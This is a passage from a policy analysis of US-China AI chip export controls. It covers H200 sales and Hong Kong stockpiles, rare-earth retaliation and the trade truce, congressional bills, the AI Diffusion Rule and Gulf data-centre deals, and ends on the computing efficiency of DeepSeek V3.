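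Many of the chips went to Hong Kong and stopped there. In early November, CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cited two people familiar with the matter who said the city held about 600,000 H200s awaiting shipment. US export controls have treated Hong Kong as part of China since 2020, so American licences could still apply there while the chips remained outside the mainland, which may help explain the stockpile.

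| Stage | Approximate number of chips | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Washington approved, December 2025 to May 2026 | 880,000 | Radar Online |
| Stored in Hong Kong, early November 2026 | 600,000 | CNA |
| Beijing might approve in total, as of July 2026 | Fewer than 200,000 | The Information, in CNA |
| Several large companies received | 10,000 each | CNA |

The estimate of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Kessler had counted hardly any there in July, so most of the stock must have arrived after that. Even at $20,000 each, 600,000 chips would be worth $12 billion, but Nvidia sold China only $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Either the estimate is too high, or Nvidia had not yet recorded many of these chips as sold. At $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 chips,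 which fits the smaller deliveries better.

According to The Information's July report, Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited quantities of H200s for training, but should use Chinese processors for inference where possible. That division suits Huawei's chips, which run finished models well but have caused trouble in training. At the utilisation assumed earlier, 10,000 H200s would take almost ten months to complete the example training run.

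On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer and then its acting chief executive, said without giving a reason that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its forecasts. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had largely refused delivery even before Nvidia stopped, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). The January rule remains in force, so Nvidia could resume sales under it if both governments allowed them. If the estimate of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong is right, the United States has already given up its best chance to withhold them.

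### Why China can withhold something too

China's best-known counter-leverage is over rare earths, a group of 17 metals with similar chemistry. Most are not especially scarce in the ground, but separating them from one another is difficult and can take hundreds of rounds of chemical treatment. China does about 90 per cent of the world's rare-earth refining and makes most of the strong permanent magnets that use these metals.

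In April 2025, two days after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and magnets containing them. Dysprosium and terbium help magnets stay strong at high temperatures in the motors of electric cars and military aircraft. Samarium goes into magnets for missiles. Chip factories need yttrium compounds to protect the inside of etching machines from the plasma that cuts the silicon. The motors that position wafers in lithography machines also use rare-earth magnets. The licences came slowly, and within weeks several carmakers were short of magnets. Ford stopped production at a Chicago plant for a week.

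In December 2024, four months before the rare-earth licensing, China imposed a narrower ban after the Biden administration restricted high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment. The ban covered exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. Gallium is used in modern radar chips, germanium in infrared lenses and fibre-optic cable, and antimony in ammunition and night-vision equipment. China also introduced stricter checks on graphite, the main material in one of a battery's two electrodes.

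China's control over the supply of these materials varies. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) cites US government estimates that China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80 per cent of its natural graphite, but only 36 per cent of its mined antimony. American buyers can therefore look elsewhere for antimony but have almost no other source of gallium.

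### The Affiliates Rule and the October escalation

On 29 September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which placed foreign companies under the same Entity List restrictions as their owners if one or more listed organisations held at least half of them. Until then, a subsidiary was generally free of the restrictions unless BIS had listed it too, so a listed company could set up a new subsidiary and continue buying. Under the rule, if one listed company owned 30 per cent of a Shenzhen chip distributor and another owned 25 per cent, the distributor was covered automatically.

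The rule probably covered thousands more companies immediately. It also addressed a real weakness, because BIS can't investigate and name subsidiaries as fast as their owners can register them.

China responded on 9 October with much wider controls on rare earths. It added five metals and extended its law to foreign-made goods, much as the United States had done with chips. A company outside China would need a Chinese licence to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. The American threshold for most goods going to China is 25 per cent. Beijing would review exports used to make advanced chips case by case, which potentially gave it a say over supplies to TSMC, Samsung and ASML. Officials could not have written such elaborate controls in ten days, so they had probably prepared them earlier and waited for an occasion to use them.

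Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff. Three weeks later he met Xi in Busan, South Korea, and they agreed on a truce. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year, and China suspended the October controls. The next month China suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony. It kept the rare earth licensing it had introduced in April, but promised to make licences easier to get.

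This was the clearest case of the United States giving up an export control under pressure. BIS had enforced the Affiliates Rule for about six weeks. The following year, it added nobody to the Entity List until November 2026, when it listed Megaspeed and six other companies. The published terms of the truce did not require this pause, but officials evidently worried about upsetting the truce. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump was asked about divisions in his government over chip controls shortly before he met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, and said, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there".

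### The truce in December 2026

The two governments have extended the truce to 10 January 2027. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Measure | Introduced | Position |
|---|---|---|
| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| China's ban on dual-use goods for the US military | December 2024 | In force |
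| China's licensing of seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
| US Affiliates Rule | September 2025 | Suspended under the truce |
| China's wider rare-earth controls | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

China renewed the gallium suspension on 24 November, three days before it was due to end. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that the suspension covers only one clause of the 2024 notice. Another clause, which bans sales of dual-use goods to American military users or for military purposes, still applies, so an American defence contractor can't lawfully use the suspension to get gallium for a radar. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, pointed out in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that ordinary licensing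 requirements also remain. Beijing can slow those licences without formally ending the truce.

The timing of the renewal suggests that Beijing wants to keep the truce for now. The renewal came eight days after the American rule on remote access and one day after the Megaspeed listing. China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures over the remote-access rule, but none followed in November. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in a syndicated report carried by NDTV that "Trump is Xi's best option" and that Beijing needed to prevent a spiral of further controls. Reimposing the rare-earth controls would end the truce and might strengthen the American officials who want tougher chip rules.

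China's leverage from rare earths has limits. It made Washington suspend the Affiliates Rule, but it did not stop the United States from issuing the remote-access rule three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Neither Trump's opening remarks there nor China's account of the meeting mentioned AI chips. If Beijing cuts off rare earths, it loses sales and gives other countries a reason to build refineries. After China restricted rare-earth exports in April 2025, the Pentagon bought a stake in the American producer MP Materials and guaranteed it a minimum price. But refineries take years to build, so China will probably keep this leverage after the present truce ends.

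Events in the next few weeks could still disrupt the arrangement. On 25 November Washington announced plans for new tariffs over excess manufacturing capacity, including a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. The two governments had not completed a smaller deal to cut tariffs on $30 billion of each other's goods. Trump and Xi expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December, which would be their fourth meeting of the year.

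### The case for selling

Supporters of sales argue that Chinese developers who use Nvidia chips will keep writing software for CUDA and will need more Nvidia chips when they expand. In July 2025 Lutnick said the aim was to sell China enough to get its developers addicted to American technology. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Foreign revenue also helps pay for Nvidia's research on its next generation of chips, and every customer who switches to Huawei helps fund Huawei's research instead.

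In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman warns that chip controls are having the same effect as earlier export controls on satellites. In 1998 he voted to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, after reports that American companies had helped China improve its rockets. Foreign manufacturers then built satellites without American parts and advertised them as free of American export rules. He says Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

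The satellite precedent is a good reason for caution about controls on products that foreign companies can already make. European manufacturers could buy or develop most satellite parts outside the United States, but Huawei can't buy EUV machines anywhere and has to rely on CXMT for new supplies of memory.

Chinese companies' behaviour supports part of the dependence argument, because after four years of controls they still badly wanted American hardware. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, weaker Nvidia graphics cards that comply with the export limits, worth more than $35 billion at list prices.

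The Chinese government, however, discouraged purchases of the H20 within weeks of Washington's reversal, and the Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remark about addiction had offended Chinese leaders. It later rationed the H200. Developers can't become more dependent on chips that their government won't let them import. Huawei's growth in the first half of 2026 also suggests that allowing sales didn't deepen China's dependence, because it came after Trump had approved the H200. By then Beijing was doing more than Washington to keep the most capable legal chips out of China, where they would compete with Huawei's.

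Beijing rations Nvidia chips, apparently because it expects them to create dependence, and supporters of the sales could cite this in their favor. Training in China does still rely on Nvidia. But the rationing makes dependence a poor reason to approve large sales, since Beijing can accept just enough chips to cover Huawei's weaknesses and refuse the rest.

The argument about research funds is also weaker while Nvidia can sell everything it makes. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule on remote access might cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion of data-centre revenue in the following year. Kress expected no effect on total revenue, because many other customers were waiting for chips. If she is right, Chinese sales now add little to Nvidia's research budget, though they would matter more if demand elsewhere fell.

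### The case against selling

Opponents say that China lacks computing power, and that selling it chips wastes the advantage the controls were meant to protect. "We are arming China by selling these chips," the Republican congressman Michael McCaul said, according to Radar Online. When Jensen Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". The committee's senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Huang of increasing Nvidia's profits for years at the expense of national security, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

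The licences support their concern about scale. If Beijing had accepted all 880,000 chips, Chinese companies would have received far more computing power in one year than Huawei was likely to make. The deliveries so far are much less alarming, because they gave only a few companies 10,000 H200s each. That is a useful addition to their training clusters, but they remain far behind American developers with hundreds of thousands of faster chips. The records do not show that any licensed chip went to the Chinese military, though outsiders would have little chance of finding out.

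A sale is also harder to undo than a rental. The United States can cut off a rented cluster in Malaysia by threatening the operator's supply of chips, but an H200 in Shanghai will keep running for years whatever Washington decides later. Renting is therefore the better way to keep Chinese developers on American technology while retaining the power to cut them off. American policy in late 2026 does not favour renting. A foreign data centre needs a licence to provide Chinese companies with more than 757 H100s, yet Washington has licensed individual Chinese companies to own up to 100,000 H200s.

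A year in which Beijing allowed free imports would provide the strongest evidence for either side. Without one, it remains uncertain how far Nvidia could win customers back from Huawei. The past year does show that a US licence matters much less than both sides in Washington assumed, since Beijing's fear of dependence preserved much of the chip shortage that the US government had been prepared to relieve.

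### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Congress has tried to limit the president's freedom to approve such sales. In 2025 Republican senator Jim Banks proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have let American companies buy AI chips before sellers could send them to China. Nvidia lobbied against it with the White House's support, and Congress dropped it from the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

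The AI OVERWATCH Act is the successor to that effort. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 to advance a version that would treat chip licences somewhat like arms sales. The Commerce Department would have to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain exports to China, and Congress could block a licence by enacting a joint resolution, as Kasanmascheff (2026) explains in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. The president could veto the resolution, so Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each chamber to stop a sale he wanted.

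Banks got a stricter version into the Senate's defence bill in July, as WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reports. This version would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and it aims to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips remotely. A fixed ban would prevent the president from offering those chips in negotiations, whereas the House version would only give Congress time to object.

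On 3 December, shortly before the hearing with Huang, Scott agreed to include the act in the final defence bill, along with the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. House and Senate leaders had already approved all three. Both chambers still have to pass the bill, but they have passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The Democrats' victory in the November elections also makes later attempts at tighter controls more likely. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them a Senate majority of 56 to 44 and a House majority of at least 259 to 173.

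Beijing may object most to the MATCH Act's restrictions on chipmaking equipment. Chim Lee, an analyst at the Economist Intelligence Unit, told CNA that these were likely to be "a pretty big red line". If Congress passes the three bills in December, Trump would have fewer controls he could offer to relax when negotiating the next extension of the truce, and China would have a new reason to revive its own controls.

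The ban on Blackwell sales might change less than its supporters hope. Trump already says he opposes selling those chips to China now, but he told Fox News in November that he might allow it in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. That would be late 2028 at the earliest. An 18-month ban that began in January 2027 could end in July 2028, months before that. Unless Congress renewed it, the president could then offer Blackwell chips to Beijing as he had offered the H200.

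## The AI Diffusion Rule, the Gulf data centres and the supply of power

Even when the United States licenses a chip for export to a friendly country, American officials need permission to inspect it there and can't take it back. The Biden administration tried to set in advance how much computing power each country could have. The Trump administration dropped that plan and negotiated with individual buyers instead. The biggest deals were with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, where developers hope to get electricity sooner than in much of the United States.

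### The AI Diffusion Rule's three groups of countries

BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. Companies had until 15 May to comply. The rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, but exempted some buyers and set limits for others. The White House said in *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that it wanted to keep chips from adversaries and avoid moving frontier AI abroad.

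The text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), treats three groups of countries differently:

- **Close partners:** Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Norway and ten members of the European Union. Companies based there could buy without limit, once they had promised not to pass the chips on or rent them to outsiders for training the most advanced models.
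- **Embargoed countries:** the D:5 countries and Macau, for which BIS would still presume denial.
- **Everyone else:** more than 100 countries, including Poland, Switzerland, India, Israel, Singapore, the UAE and Saudi Arabia. BIS would approve sales up to a cap for each country and refuse the rest.

The table converts the limits for this last group into chips.

| Buyer | Limit in TPP (millions) | H100s | B300s |
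|---|---|---|---|
| One customer's small orders, per year | 26.9 | 1,700 | 500 |
| One country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 | 49,900 | 14,600 |
| The same country after an agreement with Washington | 1,580 | 99,800 | 29,300 |
| One approved national operator in one country, by 2027 | 5,064 | 319,900 | 93,800 |

A government could double its cap by aligning its export controls and technology security with American policy. The caps were less strict than they look, because 50,000 H100s could complete the example training run from the first section in about 58 days. But like BIS's other fixed limits, they got tighter with each new generation of chips.

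Small orders needed no licence and didn't count towards the cap. As WilmerHale point out, the allowance for these orders was more than twice the 12 million TPP at which the November 2026 rule on remote access applies. A smuggler with 19 apparently unrelated companies could have bought enough H100s for the example run in a year. Sellers had to notify BIS before shipping the equivalent of about 200 H100s, so officials would have had some chance of noticing the scheme.

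### Approved operators and model weights

Large data-centre companies could avoid the country caps by getting approved as a "validated end user". A company from the United States or a close partner country could get one approval for the whole world. It could then put up to 25 per cent of its AI computing power outside the partner countries, with no more than 7 per cent in any one of those other countries. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have put up to 70,000 of them in the UAE. Other companies needed a separate approval for each country, and their allowance rose every few months until 2027.

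In return, operators had to meet the security standard that the US government sets for cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited assessor would check this every year. Server rooms could not have windows, and guards or alarms had to bring a response within 15 minutes. Operators had to deny unescorted access to people who had worked for the Chinese government or military, stop depending on advanced Chinese chips, and send BIS an inventory twice a year. Applicants for national approval also had to show how they could verify that their chips had stayed in the country, for example by measuring signal delays.

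Operators needed permission to train the most advanced closed models in middle-group countries. They could adapt an existing one, using up to 25 per cent of the computing that went into training it, and they could rent out chips for inference.

The rule also created the first American export control on model weights, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025). The control covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, and BIS would have denied licences by default for recipients based outside the United States and its close partners. A closed model trained in Abu Dhabi would also have come under American law, because its developer had used US-controlled chips.

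BIS exempted any model whose weights the developer had published. It also exempted closed models trained with less computing power than it would take to match the best published model. The threshold would therefore rise as open-weight models improved. This made sense, since restricting a closed model achieves little when anyone can download an equally good one, but it also let whichever company published the best weights, even a Chinese one, partly determine which models the control covered.

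### Objections and repeal

American chip and cloud companies attacked the rule before it had any practical effect. Glueck (2025), an executive vice president at Oracle, which builds data centres around the world, called a draft "highly complex and wildly overbroad" in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*. NVIDIA complained of a "200+ page regulatory morass" and argued that the rule would control technology already found in gaming computers. Two European commissioners objected that the limits covered 17 of the EU's 27 members (Science|Business, *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions*, 2025).

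Microsoft made a narrower and more persuasive case in *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*. It wanted to keep the security conditions but drop the caps. It argued that customers in Poland or India would not build on American technology if they couldn't be sure of buying more later, and would turn to China instead. BIS had added to this worry by declining to set caps for the years after 2027 (BIS, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025).

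The threat of losing customers to China was weaker in the short run than the companies suggested. By Kessler's estimate, Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025, and it had plenty of buyers at home. But a data centre lasts much longer than a three-year cap, so a customer would also have to guess what Huawei could sell in 2030. At least one AI company, Anthropic, supported the rule and wanted BIS to reduce the allowance for small orders.

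On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gave as reasons the burden on American companies and the offence to "second-tier" countries. Trump was visiting the Middle East that week, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*.

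BIS promised a replacement but struggled to produce one. In February 2026 the Commerce Department circulated a draft that set different rules for three sizes of order, described in Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. Buyers of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300s would get quick approval. Buyers placing medium-sized orders would have to accept American inspections. Anyone installing 200,000 or more in one country would need an agreement between governments and have to invest in AI infrastructure in the United States. The department withdrew the draft in March without explanation.

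The November 2026 rule finally removed the Diffusion Rule from the regulations, with a note that it "has never been enforced", The Vanguard USA reported. Even without it, sellers needed a licence under the older controls for about 40 countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, according to Legal 500. Without published caps, officials could decide how many chips each Gulf buyer would get and what to ask for in return.

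### The campuses in Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia

During Trump's visit to the UAE in May 2025, the two governments announced a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. G42, an Emirati AI company chaired by the country's national security adviser, is building it. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with 100,000 for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there.

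Saudi Arabia's counterpart is Humain, which belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. The companies announced these plans and licences during 2025:

| Project | Owner or builder | Main operators | Planned power | Chips licensed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi campus | G42 | G42 and American cloud companies | 5 GW | Up to 35,000 GB300s for G42 |
| Stargate UAE, part of that campus | G42 | OpenAI and Oracle | 1 GW, with the first 200 MW planned for 2026 | Not announced separately |
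| Microsoft's UAE data centres | Microsoft and G42's data-centre company | Microsoft | 200 MW expansion | Equivalent of 60,400 A100s |
| Humain's Saudi data centres | Humain | Humain and partners, including Musk's xAI | About 2 GW by 2030 | Up to 35,000 GB300s |

If the Commerce Department counted each GB300 as one processor with the TPP of a B300, 35,000 of them have a combined TPP of 1.89 billion. That is 2.4 times the Diffusion Rule's cap for a whole country, and almost exactly the 1.899 billion that the rule would have allowed an approved national operator in early 2026. The administration had rejected the rule's method, but its first big Gulf licences were similar in size to that allowance. The 500,000 chips a year in the Reuters report would far exceed it.

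Deliveries are harder to trace than licences. A licence for 35,000 chips sets an upper limit but doesn't show how many Nvidia has shipped. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had gathered the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE under licences from the Biden administration. Measured by TPP, that is about 6,800 H100s, a fifth of what the example training run needs.

The Commerce Department attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements" to the G42 and Humain licences but did not publish them in full. The Diffusion Rule's security terms were public, so people could judge whether they were strict enough. Tom's Hardware reports that licences for Nvidia and Cerebras, another American chip company, required the Gulf states to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar they spent at home. That condition brings money to the United States but does not prevent the misuse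 of chips in Abu Dhabi.

### Control after delivery

The United States' strongest means of control is to withhold the next shipment. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips draws about 145 kilowatts, or about 2 kilowatts a chip, and cooling and other equipment might raise that to 2.5. At that rate, the full Abu Dhabi campus would hold about 2 million chips. A shipment of 35,000 would use less than 90 megawatts, under 2 per cent of the planned power, so G42 needs many more American licences to fill the campus. This leverage is greatest while the buildings are mostly empty and shrinks as they fill, although the owners will still want newer chips every few years.

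Washington could also stop suppliers from repairing the machines. Large clusters break down often. While training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, more than half of them caused by GPU problems. An operator that couldn't get spare parts could take them from other machines, but it would lose capacity month by month.

Software gives less immediate control. Chips keep working with the drivers already installed, and Nvidia says its chips have no kill switch. If Nvidia stopped providing updates, the operator would have trouble running new models efficiently and fixing security flaws, but existing programs would still run.

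An American operator can act much faster. Microsoft or OpenAI can lock out users, erase model weights and shut machines down from another continent, and an American court can order them to. For chips that G42 owns and runs itself, the US government has to rely on G42's cooperation. The Emirati government could take over a data centre, whoever runs it. BIS evidently considered this possible, because the Diffusion Rule required operators to have procedures to prevent chips from being seized.

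The November 2026 rule's limit on renting to Chinese companies also applies after delivery. A supplier shipping without a licence must now warn the recipient of this, according to National Law Review. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on particular goods or customers by writing to individual companies.

If Washington used these powers to stop shipments to Abu Dhabi over a few suspicious customers, OpenAI and Oracle would lose planned capacity and the UAE might reconsider its investments in the United States. American officials would therefore probably tolerate small violations or look for a quiet settlement. Graduated penalties, including mild ones such as delaying one shipment, would be easier to use than a complete cut-off.

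### Why developers build abroad

Companies need some data centres near their foreign customers, to reduce delays and to meet local rules on where data must stay. The Gulf states also offer land, and their sovereign wealth funds offer investment. For the largest sites, the main attraction is probably electricity. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that the company had chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked powered buildings to put them in.

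The figures in this table are for 2025 unless marked, and those for the Gulf are rough.

| | United States | China | UAE and Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity generated (TWh a year) | About 4,400 | Over 10,000 | About 600 together |
| New generating capacity (GW) | 53 | About 540 | Perhaps 5 to 15 together |
| Capacity planned or forecast for 2026 (GW) | 86 | Over 400 | No joint figure |
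| Wait for a large data centre's connection | Up to seven years in northern Virginia | No national figure | Under two years planned for Stargate UAE's first phase |
| Industrial price (US cents per kWh) | 8 to 9 | About 6 with data-centre subsidies in some provinces | About 5 in Saudi Arabia |

The capacity figures exaggerate China's lead, because most of what China adds is solar and wind, and solar panels produce nothing at night. Electricity use gives a better comparison. China used roughly 500 terawatt-hours more in 2025 than in 2024, equal to 57 gigawatts running day and night. American generation grew by about 120 terawatt-hours, or 14 gigawatts. China's growth would still supply eleven campuses the size of the one planned in Abu Dhabi.

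Developers can also face local shortages that national totals don't show. An American data centre may wait years for a transmission line or a transformer even if a power station 300 kilometres away has spare capacity. Some developers avoid this wait by installing gas turbines on site, though turbine manufacturers also have long backlogs. China's state-owned grid companies build lines to western provinces that have cheap power and that the government has chosen for data centres.

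The Gulf states have far less electricity overall, but a ruler who wants a campus can tell the state utility to supply it. Even so, a campus drawing 5 gigawatts all year would use 44 terawatt-hours, about a quarter of the UAE's current electricity output and more than its four-reactor nuclear plant at Barakah produces. The full campus will need large new power stations as well as American licences. Very hot summers also increase the electricity needed for cooling.

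### Trump's threat to tax data centres abroad

On 20 November 2026 Trump said he wanted American companies to stop building data centres abroad. "We want them to build it here," he told reporters, according to WFTV's *Trump seeks to penalize US companies that build AI data centers abroad*. He first said he would not allow foreign projects, then that companies could go ahead but would pay "a tremendous tax". His reasons were that the United States had let chip manufacturing move abroad, which he called destructive, and that China would otherwise "take all of them", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Trump Says U.S. Firms Can't Build Data Centers Overseas* (2026).

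Trump said he had not yet discussed the idea with his staff, and he named no rate, date or legal authority. Only Congress can impose a tax. He also didn't explain what would happen to projects his government had licensed, such as OpenAI's and Oracle's in Abu Dhabi.

Although a data centre in Texas is easier to control than one in Abu Dhabi, a tax on American companies would not stop foreign ones from building in the Gulf, and G42 could still apply for chips. If Microsoft and Oracle left the Gulf while the chip licences continued, the United States would lose the operators it can control most directly. It would gain more security by keeping American operators there and limiting how many chips other companies can have.

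Moving the projects to the United States would also be difficult. Voters backed limits on data centres in 53 of the 54 local ballot measures decided by that day, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026). About three-quarters of voters in the November elections told pollsters they opposed a new data centre in their community. Trump responded that communities should bargain for lower utility bills, teachers' pay or direct payments. Such deals might win over some towns, but the projects would still have to wait just as long for transmission lines.

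### 100,000 Nvidia chips and the same computing on Ascend

China has plenty of electricity but less efficient chips. To estimate how much extra electricity would make up for the difference, suppose an American developer runs 100,000 Blackwell chips in racks of 72, and a Chinese developer wants the same computing power from Huawei's CloudMatrix systems. Each CloudMatrix system has 384 chips and is as powerful as 1.7 of those racks.

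- Nvidia: 100,000 ÷ 72 ≈ 1,389 racks × 145 kW ≈ 201 MW
- Huawei: 1,389 ÷ 1.7 ≈ 817 systems × 560 kW ≈ 458 MW

To match 100,000 B300s in 16-bit arithmetic, the Chinese developer needs about 314,000 Ascend 910Cs and 2.3 times as much electricity, before cooling. The gap is wider for models that work well at 4 bits, because the 910C can't do 4-bit arithmetic. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), a match would take about 433,000 910Cs and 630 megawatts.

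The American developer pays about $150 million a year for electricity at 8.5 cents a kilowatt-hour. The Chinese developer pays about $224 million at 5.6 cents, the subsidised price that the Financial Times reported in November 2025 for data centres using Chinese chips. It would need a price of 3.7 cents to pay the same total as the American developer.

The extra $74 million is small compared with the cost of the hardware. By Woodward and Rogoyski's figures, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs costs $3 billion to $5 billion, or $750 million to $1.25 billion a year if it lasts four years. A Chinese company can afford the larger electricity bill, and the Chinese government has shown that it will pay part of the bill. Cheap power can therefore make up for a chip that uses two or three times as much energy.

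China's electricity supply can't make up for chips that Huawei can't make. The 314,000 Ascends are more than half of the 910Cs that Huawei reportedly planned to make in 2026. They would need 2.5 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, more than SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to produce that year. Matching the roughly 550,000 accelerators in Musk's Colossus 2 would take about 1.7 million 910Cs and 2.5 gigawatts. The normal growth of China's electricity supply would provide that much power in a few weeks, but Huawei would need nearly three years to make the chips at the rate planned for 2026.

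Cheap power doesn't make training any easier either, with three times as many processors to keep working together.

The cost of electricity would become a serious limit if the efficiency gap kept growing. A Chinese cluster matching 100,000 of today's Blackwells would draw 458 megawatts. If Nvidia's chips became four times as efficient while Huawei's stayed the same, a Chinese cluster matching a future American cluster of 201 megawatts would need about 1.8 gigawatts, nine times as much. Even at the subsidised price, that electricity would cost about $900 million a year, roughly as much as the American developer pays for its hardware. Huawei is improving its chips too, so the gap may not grow that far, but without EUV machines it will have trouble keeping up.

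## DeepSeek: what better algorithms and copied outputs can replace

A Chinese developer that can't get enough chips can also try to need fewer of them. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, is the best-known example. It publishes its methods in unusual detail, so outsiders can estimate how much computing power it has saved and see where it still runs short.

### What V3 cost to train

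DeepSeek released its V3 language model in December 2024 and claimed it performed about as well as the leading closed models. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says the company trained the model on 2,048 H800s, the chips Nvidia had slowed down to fit the 2022 export limits.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
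| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Final training on examples and feedback | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

This is 57 days of work for the whole cluster. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours on H100s, 11 times as many, and performed no better.

The $5.6 million is much less than DeepSeek spent on V3. It is the rent for one training run at an assumed price, and the company says the figure excludes all earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and the cost of an early version of R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, whose answers helped to train V3. At the prices Woodward and Rogoyski give for large clusters, buying 2,048 chips would cost $61 million to $102 million. Investors were still alarmed when R1 came out in January 2025, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion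 of market value in a day.

The reported hours are plausible. Training takes about six operations for each weight that a token uses, and each token uses 37 billion of V3's weights:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

For the run to finish in 2,664,000 chip-hours, each chip had to average about 343 trillion operations a second. That is 35 per cent of its rated 16-bit speed, close to the 40 per cent assumed for the example training run in the first section. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses a different formula and predicts 2.5 million chip-hours. DeepSeek therefore saved chip time mainly by designing a model that needed about a sixth of the arithmetic Belfield estimated for GPT-4.

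### Experts, compressed memory and 8-bit numbers

In an ordinary language model, every token passes through all the weights. V3 has 671 billion weights but divides most of them into "experts", and in each layer a small router chooses eight experts for each token. A model that used all 671 billion weights for every token would need 18 times as much arithmetic. It would probably also perform better, so the saving at equal quality is probably less than 18-fold.

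The experts sit on different chips, so tokens must travel between them, which is a problem on H800s because their links are slow. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on four servers and had chips process one batch while exchanging data for another. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the paper on its next major model, the company calculates that one gigabyte a second of link speed is enough to support 6.1 trillion operations a second in the expert layers. Slow links are therefore a weaker restriction than US officials assumed in 2022.

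V3 also saves memory. As a model writes, the chip stores data about each earlier token to avoid recalculating it. Standard attention, the part of the model that looks back at earlier text, would store 32,768 numbers per token in each of V3's 61 layers. V3 stores a compressed version of 576 numbers and reconstructs the rest when it needs them. At two bytes a number, a conversation of 100,000 tokens takes up 7 gigabytes instead of 400. Many competing models use simpler methods to reduce this memory, so V3's advantage over them is smaller.

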